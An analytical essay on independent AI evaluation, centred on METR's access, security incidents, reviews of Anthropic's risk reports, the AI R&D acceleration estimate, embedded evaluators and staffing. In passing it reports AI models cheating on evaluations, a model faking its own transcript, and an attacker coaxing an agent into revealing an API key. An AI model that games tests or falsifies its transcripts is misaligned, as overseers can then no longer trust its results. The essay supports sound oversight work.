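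AI companies cover much of this cost for METR. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It did its latest Claude evaluations under unpaid agreements, so no company could threaten to withhold a fee. But a company could still stop providing tokens or not invite METR to test its next model.

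This is the hardest of the complaints to fix. Where access is voluntary, an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about being left out next time, even without a threat. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for their own work, because it can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. He is right that a standard for evaluators can't create a right to access. It is unclear how much the worry affects published results, because outsiders can't see the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to publish. In one reassuring case, METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June, and OpenAI still let it investigate the Hugging Face break-in later that summer. But METR is well known, and a small firm that depends on one developer might be more cautious.

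### Why companies limit access

Companies have practical reasons to limit access, since deeper access can reveal trade secrets. For example, log-probabilities are calculated from the scores a language model gives to each possible next token. The model produces these scores by multiplying a list of *d* internal numbers by a fixed table, so every set of scores is a combination of the same *d* basic patterns, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can count the patterns and find *d*, which reveals part of the model's size and design. Access to gradients and internal activity could reveal more, possibly including some of the weights.

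Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies might also accidentally pass on secrets. This risk is hard to remove because seeing several companies is the one advantage evaluators have over developers. Similar worries limit what the public can learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

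Misuse is a more direct danger. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests would help a malicious tester carry out a cyberattack, and a list of known weaknesses in its filters would be valuable to anyone who stole the list. Companies also need staff to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often while the same people are preparing a release. Longer testing may delay that release, or leave the evaluator testing an outdated version.

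Charnock and colleagues think companies could handle most of these risks. An evaluator can fine-tune a model or examine some of its internal activity through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Temporary accounts, records of what each tester did and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries use, would limit the damage from a leak. Charnock and colleagues conclude that grey-box access is "clearly within reach" for today's companies. This seems plausible for fine-tuning, which companies have allowed before, but the researchers relied on public information and could not see what each company's security team would have to change.

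These measures mainly protect the developer. Evaluators also need to keep their test tasks secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. Anyone who provides an API can in principle read what passes through it. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, could protect both sides. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads its private tasks. Software that both have inspected then runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to share. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the model.

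Neither is ready for large-scale use. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still need everyone online at the same time, and that the tools have to become more efficient for large computations. A more basic problem is that evaluators need to read the transcripts to tell whether the model cheated, refused or ran out of tokens, which a score alone could not show. If an enclave released the full transcripts, the developer would have to trust the evaluator with much of what it wanted to hide. For now, enclaves look most useful for short questions with fixed answers, such as a confidential test of biological knowledge, and least useful for long agent tasks.

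### An evaluator's own security

Developers have more reason to share sensitive access with evaluators who can protect it. Two security incidents at METR in 2026 show how hard it is for a small organisation to protect that access.

In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently turned off its login, leaving it open to the public internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because it often uses huge numbers of tokens. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and no spending limit applied.

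In May, attackers who seemed to be after money, and possibly access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. A bug there could have given access to unpublished results, including some data from private models or from models' hidden reasoning that should not have been in the database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR's records show that the attackers touched the same part of the system in passing, but contain no sign that they found the bug or saw any private data.

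METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information to attackers and calls both near-misses. Although METR lost nothing in the May incident, it is more worrying for developers because the bug could have leaked the kind of material that companies are reluctant to share. The March theft involved models that anyone can pay to use. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate systems and added alerts for unusual spending.

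Good security also takes time away from testing. After learning of the May attack, METR shut off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out what had happened. If an evaluator had to do this during a ten-day test, it could lose much of its time with the model. Secrecy also limits the day-to-day help researchers can get from colleagues. Only the researchers on a given evaluation can see the model's output, and METR makes a private copy of its code for each evaluation. A colleague who would recognise a harness problem at once may therefore never see the transcript that shows it.

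### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice has the most specific rule on testing time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods. Developers should also give evaluation teams the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where relevant. Much of the rest depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted, since it can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these meanings to their three levels of access, but acknowledge that others could disagree with their interpretation.

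Anthropic did not necessarily break the Code by giving METR ten days with Opus 5.5, because the Code's "most" allows exceptions and Anthropic may give other testers longer. The Code also provides for testing after release, when outside evaluators should get the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning traces. That could help a lot, since evaluators would not have to finish everything before launch.

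Under the Code, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. The European AI Office held a workshop on what other qualifications to require, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report. Any fixed list of credentials will be hard to keep current, because evaluation methods can go out of date within months. For example, someone who was good at testing agents in 2024 may never have had to deal with a model that fakes its own transcript.

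AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators receive internal test results and information about the training process and known weaknesses, where relevant. Its recommendation on fine-tuning covers only models that users can fine-tune themselves. This makes sense for judging what customers might do, but it leaves out fine-tuning to find hidden abilities. The forum's separate *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) covers evaluators who work inside companies.

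Other standards deal with reporting and give evaluators no access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what developers should disclose about their tests, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Better reports would still help, because *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the level and type of access the evaluators had. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model failed after weeks of fine-tuning or after three days of prompting.

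American state law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. As enacted, it does not require developers to use an outside evaluator, and it sets no minimum level of access. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, similarly focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

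Stronger rules may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys ideas from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and fund them independently. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies choose. This is close to true for models that nobody outside the company can use before release, but "entirely" is too strong, since METR has tested Chinese models without help from any company. Mandatory audits would require companies to have an outside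 test, but would do much less for its quality if companies could still choose the evaluator, set the rate limit and decide how many days to allow.

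## Can evidence from inside a company replace tests that no longer work?

As its own tests stopped producing conclusive results, METR relied increasingly on what developers already know about their models. It sends companies questionnaires, interviews their staff, and studies their benchmark scores, staff surveys and records of AI use. In mid-2025 this evidence supplemented METR's tests. OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. That November, METR (2025) made risk assessment a separate line of work, to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. A year later it published a major assessment that relied mainly on evidence from inside Anthropic.

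Evidence from inside a company can answer some questions better than any test, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research. A test can show that a model trains a small language model quickly, but not how many researchers use the model, whether they still wait just as long for their experiments to run, or whether the company's next models improve faster as a result. Controlled experiments have trouble measuring this too. METR, for example, lost the participants who benefited most from AI and couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. A company's own records cover the whole research process, including the use of models that nobody outside can access.

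The same records are much less useful for judging misuse. Anthropic's staff use Claude for AI research every day, so they would probably notice if it became dramatically better at that work. They don't make pathogens, so their usage logs can't show how much Claude would help someone who did, and evaluators still need tests to measure that.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports set out how much danger the company thinks its models pose, and why. METR published five reviews of these reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the company's argument, which takes less work than measuring everything again. In the first review, of a pilot report, METR found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons for its redactions justified them on balance.

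METR's review of May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected mainly to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And its argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

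METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, and no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, so in May ordinary testing made up for weak evidence from inside the company.

METR also had access to more evidence than the public did. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey among the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's report. METR had received some of this evidence through other projects. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out. METR published the updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the criticism seems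 to have had some effect.

### Why staff surveys and code counts are hard to interpret

Small surveys have the same weakness as small numbers of test runs. If 20 researchers answer and none thinks the model could replace a colleague, up to 14% of similar researchers could still believe it can, at 95% confidence. Those researchers might be the ones who know best how to use the model.

The wording of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that the median reported gain was three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work, depending on the question. Both answers can be sincere, since people may use AI to quickly do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that even the lower gains were that large.

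Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the same problem about a survey at Anthropic. In its most straightforward sense, "4x" would mean that the AI helps the company as much as making its technical employees four times as fast at everything they do, including meetings and thinking. The post's author considered so large a change very unlikely. But a researcher who writes code four times as fast and does everything else at the same speed as before might also answer "4x".

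Code counts don't depend on memory, but they need just as much interpretation as evidence that does. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

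The estimated gain in research depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that coding and everything else contribute equally to research, the two multiply together, and only coding has changed. Eight times as much code would then yield √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and research doubles. The gain is smaller still if much of the new code is for things nobody needed. Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, which an evaluator with access to the code could at least check.

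### The November follow-up

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, and METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

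METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is right, because the uncertainty in such an estimate is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

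METR found this without a new test, but it needed access to both versions and staff who would recognise that the public wording was more confident than the numbers justified.

### How METR compared four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applied the same approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Because it was studying the companies' own use of AI, METR did not tie the assessment to the release of any model.

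Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own evaluations and published sources, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some of its reports for approval.

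METR acknowledged weaknesses in the process. A company could withdraw without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says no other important redactions affected the report.

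METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims it can't defend is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss because hardly anyone else has seen enough to make them.

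### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

METR's most ambitious use of evidence from inside a company so far is its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, or about 27 person-weeks. The team held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse the data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's fuller list, which also includes measurements from different stages of training and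 forecasts for a future model.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
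| Growth in AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in AECI under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, it made almost two years of progress in one year. The confidence interval runs from 18 months to nearly three years of progress. The range across methods is more worrying because it includes 1.1 times the old rate, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

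METR gives two possible explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the all-developer figure could be the misleading one.

The index also has the same problem as the tests, because it is made of benchmark scores and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. As the strongest models approach full marks on more of them, the index depends on the few that are still hard. Measuring inside the company gave METR more models and more benchmarks, but it didn't produce hard enough tasks.

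It is harder to determine how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial increase in late 2025, but guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI estimate, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

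### What an outside reader can check

Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing from the published report, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

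Some of this would clearly help competitors, so Anthropic's reason is believable. But readers lose more than they would if the redacted evidence were a simple measurement. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it. Experts could reasonably disagree about such evidence, and a reader who gets only the verdict can't tell how another expert would have judged it. According to Brinsa, the estimate of a doubling was the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

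Outsiders can examine the scores of released models, but those scores don't settle whether progress has accelerated. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, but nobody outside can test them. This part of the problem may shrink when Anthropic releases the models, because other evaluators can then check whether they are as capable as the internal scores implied.

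People can also check whether the estimate fits other facts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.

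Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra estimates the multiple at roughly four to nine, then raises the estimate for today to about ten because researchers will already have made the easiest discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

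The match makes the result more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Cotra describes the estimate as very uncertain, and the figure of twelve comes from the kind of self-report that METR had criticised in May. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the same reasoning would require a much smaller increase in labour, and a twelvefold gain would look far too high.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Anthropic had redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, so Cotra could not evaluate them. Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict about a company, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the evaluator was competent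 and critical or just friendly to the company. By that standard, the acceleration assessment does worse than the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which gave readers much more of the underlying evidence.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing offers some support. According to Cotra, the company wrote in it that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But the filing presumably relies on much of the same internal data, so it is not a separate measurement. It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred, since fast progress could both attract investors and alarm regulators. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's findings came out as the company was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

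### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic made this kind of access a standing arrangement. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff are embedded evaluators, meaning employees of a third-party evaluator who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

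OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal activity.

| Arrangement | Scope | Who controls publication | What the company can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | Risks from AI agents inside four companies | METR, but a company could withdraw early | Any non-public information about itself |
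| Acceleration assessment at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Speed of progress and AI's part in it | METR | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Employee-like access for risk assessments | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Narrow redactions only |
| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Agreed separately with each assessor | Each assessor, but OpenAI can request delays | Confidential information |

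On paper, Anthropic's new terms are better for readers than the terms of the acceleration assessment, which mostly took place before the announcement. How much better depends on what counts as narrow. Details of how Anthropic trains its models are among its most valuable secrets, and even a narrow rule might protect many of them.

OpenAI's right to request delays could matter as much as its right to redact. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a report delayed by about three months would describe models with about half the time horizon of the newest ones. A short delay to fix a security hole is reasonable, but a long one could make even an accurate report out of date by the time the public sees it.

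OpenAI's four assessors bring different skills and may catch one another's mistakes. But if each sees only its own part, they could all miss a problem that spans two parts. Anthropic's arrangement gives one team a wide view but leaves fewer people in a position to disagree with it. METR works inside both companies, but its confidentiality agreements may limit how much it can use what it has learned at one in its work at the other.

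### What embedded evaluators gain and risk

An embedded evaluator can study a model months before its release. This is especially valuable for assessing automated AI research, because a developer can use a model it never sells to build the next one. The evaluator also learns how the developer's staff get the best work out of a model, and can use this to improve outside tests. With enough time inside, an evaluator can investigate an odd result in the data instead of relying on a questionnaire answer.

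Anthropic similarly wants the arrangement to close the gap between what evaluators understand about an AI company's systems and what the company understands, without publishing information that would help competitors or criminals. It says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out, among other things, holding shares in the company.

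In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR fails the second requirement. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's later promise not to veto reports addresses only part of this criticism. By contrast, a bank examiner's powers come from the law, so a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings.

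The record so far doesn't look like capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the company it is supposed to judge. METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate in May and got much deeper access in August. In November it found that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold when it told the public it hadn't. But METR chose which criticisms to publish, and its account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that it holds some back. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

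Selected evidence is a more immediate problem, because it can mislead even a fully independent evaluator. The company decides what to record, and it knows which records exist. Midway through the acceleration assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety work. Anthropic may have had a good reason, and the check wasn't needed to estimate the speed of progress. But the decision shows that under a voluntary agreement, the company can limit what the evaluator investigates as well as what evidence it sees.

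The AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The acceleration assessment supports both points. METR had more data than any outsider before it, but still had to choose between several plausible interpretations, which took a good understanding of how companies train models. Because nobody else can repeat the work, a mistake in that choice could go unnoticed for years. METR's time horizons have many flaws, but METR published enough about them for Fithian and ErnestScribbler to redo the calculations and measure how much the flaws mattered. No one outside METR and Anthropic can do that for the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

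## Can evaluators attract and keep people with frontier skills?

Access to a company's records helps an evaluator only if the evaluator's staff can interpret them, which requires understanding how companies train models now. Most people with that understanding work for AI companies, which pay them well and give them shares.

### What company staff know

An outsider can learn a lot about evaluation from published work, including how to run an agent, write a task and calculate a confidence interval. The scarcer knowledge comes from working with the newest models every day. People who helped train a model know what the training rewarded, so they can guess where it will cheat or stop early. After months of using it, they also know which harness works best with it and how many tokens it needs. They may also have tried its successor and know how big the improvement is.

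An evaluator can acquire some of this knowledge by hiring someone who has just left a company, but the knowledge goes out of date quickly. On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score but greatly raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months later, so advice based on the older model would have been badly wrong for the newer one. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so someone who learned to set token budgets on older models would probably set them too low today.

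Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, left OpenAI in 2022, about two years before the company released its first reasoning model. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, her work there included checking code models for misalignment before release. The reasons and methods for such checks are still useful to know, unlike the quirks of those particular models. Even a one-year gap matters, because time horizons grow about tenfold a year at METR's latest rate.

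A former employee of an AI company knows what records a company is likely to keep, which questions it would find hard to answer, and whether its explanation for an odd score is believable. This judgement is a more lasting benefit than knowledge of unreleased models, which is valuable for only a few months and which a confidentiality agreement usually forbids sharing. Evaluators therefore need a regular supply of people who have recently left AI companies, or a way for their own staff to keep learning, such as embedding them in those companies.

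### Money, people and access

METR has money to hire with. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That month Business Insider published an interview with Barnes, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said that METR had been able to raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but was limited by the supply of people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said that the shortage already restricted which questions the team could study, and that tenfold growth in the field would be very welcome.

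The figures support Barnes in that money isn't the limit at METR's present size, but it would soon become one if METR found many more people. Paying all 35 people $503,000 would cost $17.6 million a year, so the $71 million in new commitments alone could cover their salaries for four years. If METR found ten times as many people and paid them the middle of its posted range, salaries would cost about $138 million a year, and the $71 million would last six months.

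The $503,000 is the top of the pay range in METR's posting for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job running evaluations. The range starts at $286,000. Older METR postings offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. Another older posting went up to $555,000, so the top figure has not risen steadily.

The skills in the evaluation posting are less specialised than the salary suggests. METR requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, such as spotting bugs in transcripts. It lists research judgement only as an advantage and doesn't ask for experience at an AI company. Part of the shortage is therefore of excellent engineers. AI companies also want them, but METR could recruit them from other industries. METR says in the same posting that its evaluations do not yet have the scale, reliability and speed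 to play a formal role in regulation.

In a 2024 forum comment, Barnes wrote that METR was somewhat short of capacity, but that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. She thought this was especially true of work that takes METR little labour, such as reviewing a company's safety plan or having a METR employee observe its processes. Hiring was already a concern, though. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, how much auditing METR did would depend partly on whether it could hire the talent without neglecting its main priority, developing the science.

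Companies have since agreed to much of what Barnes asked for. Anthropic now has METR review its risk reports and has given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. Those six are about a sixth of METR's August headcount of 35. Doing the same at Google, Meta and OpenAI would take another 18, leaving 11 for everything else, including operations and policy. Both of Barnes's statements can be right, because as access improved, the work METR could usefully do grew faster than its team.

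Each statement also suited Barnes's purpose at the time. In 2024 she was answering the suggestion that Anthropic had no capable auditor to work with, and in 2026 she was trying to recruit. Many evaluators still struggle to get access to models, which makes the staff shortage worse. An evaluator with ten days to test a model needs enough people to do the work in that time, even if it has less for them to do the following month.

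### Who has moved, and in which direction

Several people joined METR soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that governments are unlikely to restrain AI development that outsiders can't see. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported on September 11 that Benton and Josh Engels, of Google DeepMind, were moving to independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. METR now lists Engels among its technical staff.

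It also lists Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood Research. His move strengthens METR but does little for the field as a whole, because Redwood is a nonprofit that does similar independent work. Benton and Engels brought recent experience from inside two companies, which is harder to replace.

Many more people might follow. According to 金融界, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it. If 1% of them joined METR, its staff would grow by more than a third. But signing a letter is much easier than giving up company shares, and most signatories probably think they can do more good where they are.

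Moves from evaluators to AI developers are poorly documented. At least two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked for evaluators before joining OpenAI. A July 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, which they led, listed Korbak at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research. There appears to be no public count of how many people leave METR, Apollo or AISI each year, or of where they go.

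The companies' own retention rates are not much better. Stepmark's *August 7th Newsletter* relays rates of about 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, without saying over what period. Even the richest companies lose people they badly want to keep. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

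A small evaluator loses more with each departure, especially when confidentiality rules like METR's limit who may know about a project. If one of three people on a secret evaluation leaves, no colleague outside the team knows the work well enough to step in. Companies also restrict who knows their secrets, but they have far more people to spread the knowledge across.

### The October 2026 dismissals

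News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that some material may have reached an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

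The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed his firing on how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

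Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow, especially if the rules are vague about what the evaluator may know. An outsider who hasn't seen the messages has little basis for judging either account.

The dismissals could still affect evaluators, whoever is right. An evaluator learns a lot from employees who explain a strange result or mention a record it didn't know to ask for. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they may say to METR will probably say less. Long before this case, Barnes had written that companies have many informal ways to discourage criticism, such as losing interest in joint research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

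But OpenAI kept its ties with METR. The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third parties work inside the company, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. It would help if such agreements also stated what employees may discuss with an embedded evaluator and whom they should ask when they aren't sure.

### Government bodies

AISI shows that a government can build a serious technical team. It began work in November 2023, and within about a year it described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, led by world-class researchers, but didn't give a headcount or salaries. No comparison of pay and technical staff at AISI, the American CAISI and the European AI Office is readily available, so it is hard to judge whether any of them can compete for staff with METR, let alone with OpenAI.

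Some of AISI's researchers come through academia and fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland* describes a typical route. Stickland took a doctorate at Edinburgh, did research at New York University, was a MATS fellow, and then joined AISI. He has since mentored fellows.

Governments also borrow expertise from nonprofits. The European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance, AISI has donated to METR, and at least one government unit uses Hawk, software METR released for running evaluations on a large scale. This is a sensible way to get scarce skills quickly, but it means that several governments and the largest AI companies depend partly on the same few dozen people. If METR misunderstands something about a new model, the officials it advises may well repeat the mistake.

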